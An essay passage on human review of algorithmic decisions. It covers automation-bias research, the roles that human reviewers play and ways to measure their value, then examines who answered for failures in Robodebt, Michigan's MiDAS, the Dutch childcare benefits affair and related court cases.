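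Green also argues that the policies do harm. An agency that wants a controversial system can promise that a person will review every output. The promise reassures the public and makes the purchase easier to defend, but it doesn't fix the system's faults. If the system fails, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. He would also let the public examine and reject the agency's case.

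The claim about people's abilities has more support now than when Green made it, but it is too sweeping. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the tasks or knowledge of them. The evidence was much weaker or absent where experts did something close to their real job. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public abandoned their own answer for the AI's wrong one in 9.0 per cent of cases, and cadets at West Point, the American military academy, did so in 3.9 per cent. But the radiologists and the doctors in Pakistan were experts too, so expertise reduces the problem without removing it.

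The claim about legitimacy is plausible but harder to test, because a survey of policies cannot show whether agencies would have bought fewer bad systems if nobody had offered human review as a safeguard. Green's remedy does not depend on that claim. Someone who believes in supervised delegation could accept the remedy in full, since it only requires the deployer to prove that the supervision is real. Walter (2023) reached the same position in a policy brief on the AI Act, recommending human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

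### Nine jobs for the human in the loop

The arithmetic assumes that the reviewer is there to catch errors, but legislators often intend a different role or have not decided on one. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine roles, shown here with examples from the housing office.

| Role | Purpose | What the housing officer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias and outputs that do not suit the situation | Notice that the score ignored a doctor's letter |
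| Resilience | Step in when the system breaks down | Stop using it when every applicant scores 31 |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Write the refusal letter |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected | Meet the applicant and hear him out |
| Accountability | Bear responsibility | Answer for the refusal |
| Stand-in | Show that human values had a place in the process | Sign on behalf of the council |
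| Friction | Slow the process down | Wait a day before sending a refusal |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | Keep a post that software could replace |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Tell the applicant how to correct his form |

The officer may do some of these jobs well and others badly. She could treat the applicant kindly and explain the refusal clearly, but never notice that the score was wrong. Some of the jobs also conflict, because a person whose job is to slow decisions down will hinder a quick shutdown when a system is failing.

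Crootof and colleagues criticise what they call the MABA-MABA trap, named after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a flexible person to a rigid algorithm and expect to get the strengths of both. The person may be tired and unable to follow the algorithm, and the algorithm's designers may have assumed that somebody was watching. Crootof and colleagues recommend that the law specify the person's role and then regulate the people, software and organisation together, as American regulators do for railways and nuclear reactors.

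This helps to explain why a poor catch rate in the experiments is much more damaging to the case for supervised delegation than to the strict view. Supervised delegation is supposed to ensure that people correct the system's errors. Defenders of the strict view mainly want someone to justify the decision and respect the person affected, and a poor catch rate does not show that nobody did.

### Whether better design helps

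Supporters of supervised delegation reply that most of these reviewers worked under bad conditions, and that deployers could improve them. The evidence is uneven.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, suggests that a judge should enter her reasons before a sentencing system shows its risk score, and reconcile the two if they differ. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which people relied less on AI if they had to decide first. But *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found that deciding first made no clear difference. Seventy American doctors diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who saw its analysis first averaged 85 per cent. Those who answered first averaged 75 per cent, then 82 per cent after seeing the analysis and revising their answers.

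The system averaged 87 per cent on its own, so agreeing with it was usually right, and the researchers had planted no errors. The trial is therefore better evidence on whether deciding first improves average results than on whether it helps people catch mistakes. Everett and colleagues also found that when the doctor answered first, the system's supposedly independent analysis tended to repeat the doctor's ideas. A deployer that wants two separate opinions has to keep the person and the system from seeing each other's answers until both have answered.

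Warning reviewers about particular outputs has the best evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The signal showed them which recommendations needed the most attention, which general training cannot do. It will fail when all the models make the same mistake, and reviewers may then check an output marked green even less closely.

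A deployer can slip known mistakes into a reviewer's queue, see whether she finds them and tell her the result. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of harmless bags. The trials with doctors show that planted errors are a good way to measure review, but they did not test whether reviewers improve with regular practice on them. Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had been right. The deployer must also remove the planted errors before they reach a real applicant.

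**Smaller caseloads** would give reviewers more time for each case. Green told the Financial Times in 2025 that human overseers "are on a tight schedule", according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). More time seems obviously helpful, and at Jobindex more deliberation was associated with fairer lists, but none of these studies randomly assigned some reviewers fewer cases. Extra time also does little for someone with nothing to check the output against. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify independently.

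Explanations of a system's output do not reliably help a reviewer supervise it. *Trusting the Tool* notes that they can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. If the housing system cites a doctor's letter on page 12 that predicts a quick decline, the officer can read the letter, but if it reports that age contributed minus four points, she has no way to check. So a person can supervise a system whose workings she does not understand, provided she knows the subject and has independent evidence about the case. Without that evidence, a detailed explanation may only make her more confident.

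An auditor with 200 of the shortlists from Wilson and colleagues' experiment would almost certainly have noticed the bias. American lenders have looked for such patterns of bias for decades because fair lending law requires it. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black and Bogen (2026) interviewed 35 people involved in this work. They found that lenders had a basic level of anti-discrimination practice that was largely missing in other industries, mainly because regulators examined lenders regularly. How thoroughly lenders tested their models varied widely, and programmes often had to compete with business goals. An audit of this kind can reveal that a system disadvantages women, but it will not identify an individual woman whose income the system misread.

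### What a deployer should measure

For a decision with two possible outcomes, a deployer can find out whether its review helps by looking only at the reversals, without knowing the system's error rate. Review removes more errors than it adds if more than half of the reversals are correct. In the example, reviewers reversed 340 outputs, of which 150 had been wrong and 190 right, so only 44 per cent of the reversals were correct.

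Independent experts who reassess, blind, the decisions that reviewers reversed should also get some that reviewers left unchanged, so that they cannot guess which are which. The deployer can give more weight to errors that do more harm.

Counting reversals does not show how many errors the reviewers missed. A random sample of 1,000 outputs would contain only about 50 errors, too few to distinguish a catch rate of 30 per cent from one of 38 per cent. Several hundred planted errors would give a much better estimate, as long as they resemble the system's real mistakes. The deployer should also ask some staff to decide the same cases without the system. If they get 800 in 10,000 wrong, the system with poor review still makes fewer errors than they do, and the system alone makes slightly fewer again.

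All this requires a right answer, or at least experts who agree on one. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that overseers must protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and that EU courts have judged discrimination more by context and intuition than by statistics. If two experienced housing officers, working separately, disagree in 15 per cent of files about whether the applicant is "vulnerable", the difference between 500 and 540 errors in 10,000 means nothing. The council could still test whether the score misses facts that both officers think important, or treats similar applicants differently. But it could not honestly say that its reviewers correct the system's mistakes, because nobody has established what counts as a mistake in the disputed cases.

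## Who answers when delegation fails

When a system makes a mistake and its reviewer misses it, somebody still has to put things right. This matters most to people who would allow any tool, but it also matters to those who hold the strict view. Their objection that machines cannot answer for their output is weaker if the people in charge do not answer for it either.

Answering for a decision can mean compensating the victim, explaining how the decision came about, or taking the blame for it. A government can pay everyone it harmed without saying which official was at fault, and a regulator can strike off a professional without compensating her victims. Inquiries and courts have examined three benefits programmes, in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, closely enough to show how far the victims were compensated, how fully the decisions were explained, and how much of the blame anyone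 took.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and looked for welfare overpayments. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces a Royal Commission's overview of the method. A computer compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income the recipient had declared to the benefits agency. If the figures differed and the recipient did not explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. It then raised a debt for every fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit paid.

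The law, however, based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. Suppose a woman claims benefits for 13 fortnights while she is out of work, then finds a job and earns A$2,000 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights of the year. She owes nothing, but averaging spreads her A$26,000 across the year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while she was on benefits.

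The agency had compared these records for years, but compliance officers used to review the most suspicious cases, about 20,000 a year. They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, made the employer supply exact pay details. Robodebt removed that step and left people to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. From September 2016 the agency sent 20,000 letters a week. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

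Officials had many warnings. In 2014 government lawyers advised that averaging might conflict with the legislation. Tribunal members later cancelled individual debts because an average could not prove them. The agency corrected those cases but kept averaging, which was easier because nobody published the rulings. In 2018 outside solicitors drafted advice that the method was unlawful, and nobody acted on it. When a woman challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the agency recalculated it as nil, hoping to end the case. That November, the agency stopped relying solely on averages after the Solicitor-General advised against doing so, and it settled a second court case soon afterwards.

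The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. A class action brought them a further A$112 million in 2022, but Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* notes that 54 per cent of recipients got less than A$300. The claimants' lawyers appealed, using what the Royal Commission had uncovered, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. According to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of A$3,800 each. Robodebt affected an estimated 450,000 people and has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. Individually assessed payments are likely to start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

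Few officials were penalised. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reports that 12 of the 16 people investigated had broken the public service's code of conduct, 97 times in all. Only the four who still worked in the public service received sanctions, which ranged from reprimands and fines to demotions. The law did not allow sanctions against people who had left, although some of their breaches might have justified dismissal. They must disclose the findings, if asked, when they apply for public service work in the next five years. ACOSS, a welfare organisation, points out that those who had left included two former agency heads with 25 breaches between them.

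In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission also reported on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. *Operation Myrtleford* concluded that two senior officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the proposal for cabinet, and Wilson had misled the Ombudsman two years later. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because their key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

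### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Between 1 October 2013 and 31 August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. When a claimant's records did not match an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If they did not reply in time, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud without any official reviewing the case. The state could then demand the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

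Fraud requires an intention to deceive. Two records can also disagree because an employer made a mistake or the claimant misunderstood a form, so somebody has to ask why they disagree. MiDAS skipped that step and treated a claimant's failure to respond as fraud.

InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the state acknowledged an error rate of 93 per cent where no human had reviewed the findings. In Undark in 2020, the journalist Stephanie Wykstra reported later state figures that covered more cases. Of the 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone, 85 per cent were wrong. Even when a person had taken some part, 44 per cent of another 22,589 findings were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap does not measure the effect of human involvement.

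The agency stopped the automatic findings after less than two years, but compensation took much longer. Claimants sued in 2015 over what the State of Michigan (2022) described as the wrongful seizure of pay and tax refunds without due process. A judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that about 3,000 people share it, which works out at roughly $6,700 each.

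The agency had first estimated that MiDAS affected more than 40,000 people, so fewer than one in ten received anything from this settlement. One reason was that the state's Supreme Court had barred claims from people who did not give notice within six months of losing their money. According to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), the judge congratulated the lawyers on winning full compensation or better for those they "were able to properly represent". Many of the others had their fraud findings reversed under a separate agreement in 2017, and often got a refund, but they received no damages for the harm the accusation had caused them in the meantime.

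Michigan's taxpayers funded the settlement. The contractors behind MiDAS paid $180,000 to four claimants who sued them separately, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. The settlements ended these claims without a finding that any particular official was to blame. In 2022 the agency's new director announced that the state would spend $78 million to replace the system, nearly four times what the 3,000 claimants received.

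### The Dutch benefits affair

The Dutch tax office, which paid parents a childcare benefit, used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for risk, but people stayed in the process. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), nationality was one of the inputs, and applications with high scores went to an official, who received no explanation of the score.

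The official's decision could ruin a family because the tax office then stopped the benefit and demanded back everything it had paid, sometimes over a tiny mistake. A parent who had received €10,000 but failed to pay €200 of her own share of the costs could have to return the full €10,000. No official was willing to ask whether the penalty fitted the mistake. Until October 2019, judges didn't ask either, because the highest administrative court accepted that the law required full repayment, so parents who appealed usually lost.

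DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that between 2004 and 2019 the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Over 1,600 of their children went into care, though DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) puts the number at 3,104. Neither figure measures how many removals the benefits affair caused. One couple's fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and their two daughters went into care. Of 722 families who had asked for help by early 2024, 23 had their children back at home.

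NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) summarises a parliamentary inquiry that blamed the government, parliament and the courts. The cabinet had resigned over the affair in January 2021, but Mark Rutte returned as prime minister after the election. Also in January 2021, prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax office, although the finance ministry had reported it to them.

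The state offered each recognised victim at least €30,000 but has had trouble establishing who the victims were. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that about 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to, which would come to €600 million if each received €30,000. According to NL Times (2026), the ministry told NRC it could not know the number without reassessing every file. Officials had assumed the tax office's records of its letters were incomplete, so they chose to believe parents who said they had never received one. That was probably fairer than making victims prove a negative, as Robodebt had done. But an agency that cannot reconstruct its own decisions will either turn away real victims or compensate people it never harmed.

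### Simple rules can do as much harm

Opacity cannot fully explain these failures, because Robodebt and MiDAS mostly applied rules that people had written. Robodebt's income averaging, for example, was simple division by 26. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) contrasts such programs with systems that learn from data, which behave far less predictably.

Robodebt was still opaque to its victims. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, and Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* notes that the details emerged only through Senate hearings, court cases and the Royal Commission. This kind of opacity is easier to fix than a neural network's. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review and let independent experts examine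 the rules. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions.

Robodebt is a difficult case for supervised delegation because some officials did understand the scheme. Their lawyers had identified its flaw before it started. A rule requiring deployers to understand their systems would have changed little unless someone also had the power and the will to stop the scheme. In the Dutch case, a fully transparent risk score might have revealed the discrimination sooner, but the tax office would still have demanded €10,000 over a €200 mistake.

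### A Nevada judge whom nobody can sue

Australia and Michigan had to pay, but a judge who delegates her rulings usually does not have to. A federal court confirmed this on 12 August 2026 in *Phillips v Parlade*, which *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies* (Berman, 2026) reports. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, sued Mari Parlade, the state judge in his family law case, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling.

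American judges are immune from damages claims over their judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they clearly had no jurisdiction. Phillips tried to overcome this immunity with a version of the strict view. He argued that issuing a ruling is not a judicial act if no human thought went into it, and that a judge who delegates all of her decision-making has no jurisdiction.

Judge Gloria Navarro rejected both arguments. The ruling, quoted by Reason, lists what courts consider when they ask whether an act is judicial:

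- whether it is a normal judicial function
- whether the events took place in the judge's chambers
- whether the dispute centred on a case pending before the judge
- whether it arose from a confrontation with the judge in her official capacity.

None of these has to do with how the judge reached her conclusion. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, so the judge was immune. Phillips had cited no authority for his argument about jurisdiction. In *Pintarich*, by contrast, the Australian judges held that without a mental process there was no decision.

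Navarro did not find that Parlade had used AI or decide whether a judge may rely on it completely. The law professor Eugene Volokh writes in *Reason* that a litigant can still raise the point on appeal to a state court or in a disciplinary complaint. The case was also a weak test because the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada had already asked, in its *Order to Show Cause*, why it should not declare Phillips a vexatious litigant.

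Phillips's argument deserves a better answer than it got. Immunity exists so that judges can use their judgment without fear of the losing side, and a judge who used none has no judgment for immunity to protect. But a court could establish that she used none only by questioning her about how she reached her ruling, and any disappointed litigant could demand this by alleging that she had used AI. Appeal and discipline mostly avoid that problem and can produce a new ruling or a sanction, as *ARIHQ* and the referral in *FJL v TGO* did, but they do not compensate the litigant for what was lost in the meantime.

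### The nearest human, or nobody

When an organisation looks for someone to blame, it may pick the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame when a system she had little control over fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

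In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. The operator employed to supervise the car was watching a television show on her phone. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had neglected her job, but people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely requires them to intervene.

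The housing officer with two dozen files is in a similar position. If the man with the score of 31 dies on the street, the refusal will bear her signature, not the supplier's name. Laws that require a human reviewer may therefore give organisations someone to blame, as Green warned. A fair rule would blame her only for mistakes she had the information, time and authority to catch, and would hold whoever gave her the files responsible for the rest.

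The opposite worry is that when many people contribute to a failure, nobody takes the blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. In its Robodebt inquiry, the Australian Public Service Commission's taskforce concluded that no one person was accountable for the whole scheme, and repeatedly saw very senior leaders blame their peers, superiors and junior staff. Many said they had been too busy to notice the risks. The taskforce answered that delegating functions "is not the same as delegating accountability", and that leaders must look for signs of trouble in the work they hand over.

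Both worries are justified, but in different kinds of organisation. Robodebt and MiDAS saved money by removing the official at the end of the process, which left no obvious scapegoat and spread responsibility among the people who had designed and approved the systems. An organisation that keeps a nominal reviewer makes it easier to blame her instead of those people. Requiring an official to sign off on decisions in a scheme like Robodebt could therefore have made accountability worse, because an inquiry might have stopped at that official.

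The taskforce did find individuals at fault, but so many people had been involved that the work was slow, and by the time it ended most of those at fault could no longer be punished. A deployer could avoid some of this by making a named senior person responsible for each system before it goes into use. British banks must already do something similar by assigning each main area of the business to a senior manager, whom regulators can fine if she did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Spain's Article 41 does only part of this, because it names a responsible body rather than a person.

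### What each remedy delivers

Victims who want money, an explanation and someone to blame usually have to use several procedures to get them.

| Remedy | Compensation | Explanation | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annulment by a court or tribunal | Removes the decision, but usually pays nothing for the delay | Says what was legally wrong with this decision | Rarely goes beyond criticism in the ruling |
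| Repayment | Returns what the deployer took | None required | None |
| Damages | Covers further losses that the victim can prove | Good after a trial, poor after a settlement | Usually falls on the organisation |
| Professional discipline | None | Covers one person's conduct | Falls on that person, if the regulator still has power over her |
| Regulatory fine | None, because the state keeps the money | Depends on how much the regulator publishes | Usually falls on the organisation |
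| Public inquiry | None directly | The fullest | Can name people but not punish them |

Annulment works best against a single bad decision. The Australian tribunals cancelled many debts without stopping Robodebt, because each ruling bound the agency only in that person's case. A court's formal declaration that income averages could not prove a debt was much harder to ignore. Annulment also helps someone who has already lost her home less than it helps a care home that wants its arbitration heard again.

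**Damages** depend on finding a defendant who can be sued and can pay. California's AB 316 helps by removing an excuse, and the *Workday* ruling helps by adding the supplier as a possible defendant. But most large claims settle, and a settlement can leave victims knowing little about what happened. The Australian government settled the first Robodebt class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. The public learned how officials had behaved only from the Royal Commission in 2023, and the victims' lawyers then used its findings to win four times as much compensation.

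Professional discipline can hold individuals responsible, but only those who belong to a profession or still hold the job. Courts can sanction a lawyer for a false citation within months because her name is on the document and she needs her licence. A data scientist who chose the threshold in a scoring system usually has no licence to lose. The Royal Commission proposed letting the authorities make a formal disciplinary declaration against former officials, which would close part of the gap in the public service.

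Fines are a better penalty for companies than for governments. A deployer that breaks article 22 of the GDPR risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021 over its use of nationality data, but this only moved public money from one part of the state to another. The fine still had some value because it came with an official finding that the tax office had discriminated.

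Compensation does not satisfy everyone. Under Robodebt the government took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She told reporters that the lack of consequences for officials was "grossly disappointing but not surprising", according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reports that the commission at first refused to investigate, partly because it could neither compensate victims nor impose sanctions. But for people like her, an official finding against a named person may be worth something on its own.

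### Whether liability changes what deployers do

The benefits cases provide little evidence that deployers take more care when they have to pay for mistakes, as supporters of user liability expect. Ministers expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and the scheme has cost more than that. If the government had foreseen this cost, it might never have started the scheme. But the final settlement came 11 years after the cabinet approved the scheme, under a different government, and none of the money came from the people who had made the decision.

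Litigation helped to end the scheme. When one woman sued, the agency tried to end her case, and it later gave up averaging when it faced a court ruling that would have applied to everyone. So the prospect of losing in court can change a deployer's behaviour, but sometimes only towards the person who sues. Michigan stopped its automatic findings in the year claimants went to court, eight years before the final settlement. Bad publicity may have mattered as much as the lawsuits.

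In *JAMA* in 2020, Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed dozens of studies of medical malpractice law, most of which found no clear link between a higher risk of being sued and better care. Insurance weakens doctors' incentive to be careful, and many deployers of AI will be insured too.

The rising number of American lawyers caught with invented citations does not show whether sanctions have made lawyers more careful, because lawyers also use AI much more than they used to. To find out, someone would have to check a random sample of court filings from each year and calculate what share of those written with AI contained false citations.

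For decisions about people, the best evidence would come from comparing deployers that face a new liability with similar deployers that do not. Suppose one state makes lenders pay for wrongful automated refusals and its neighbour does not. Independent assessors review a random sample of refusals from both states, from before and after the law took effect, without knowing the state or year of each file. If the share of wrongful refusals falls from 8 to 5 per cent in the first state and from 8 to 7 per cent in the second, the law probably accounts for about two percentage points of the first state's three-point fall.

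The assessors should count wrong decisions rather than new policies, because a frightened deployer may respond with disclaimers and signatures that help nobody. They should also look for lenders that have returned from an accurate system to less accurate staff. A lender might also become much more careful with business customers who have lawyers but no more careful with someone applying for a $500 loan.
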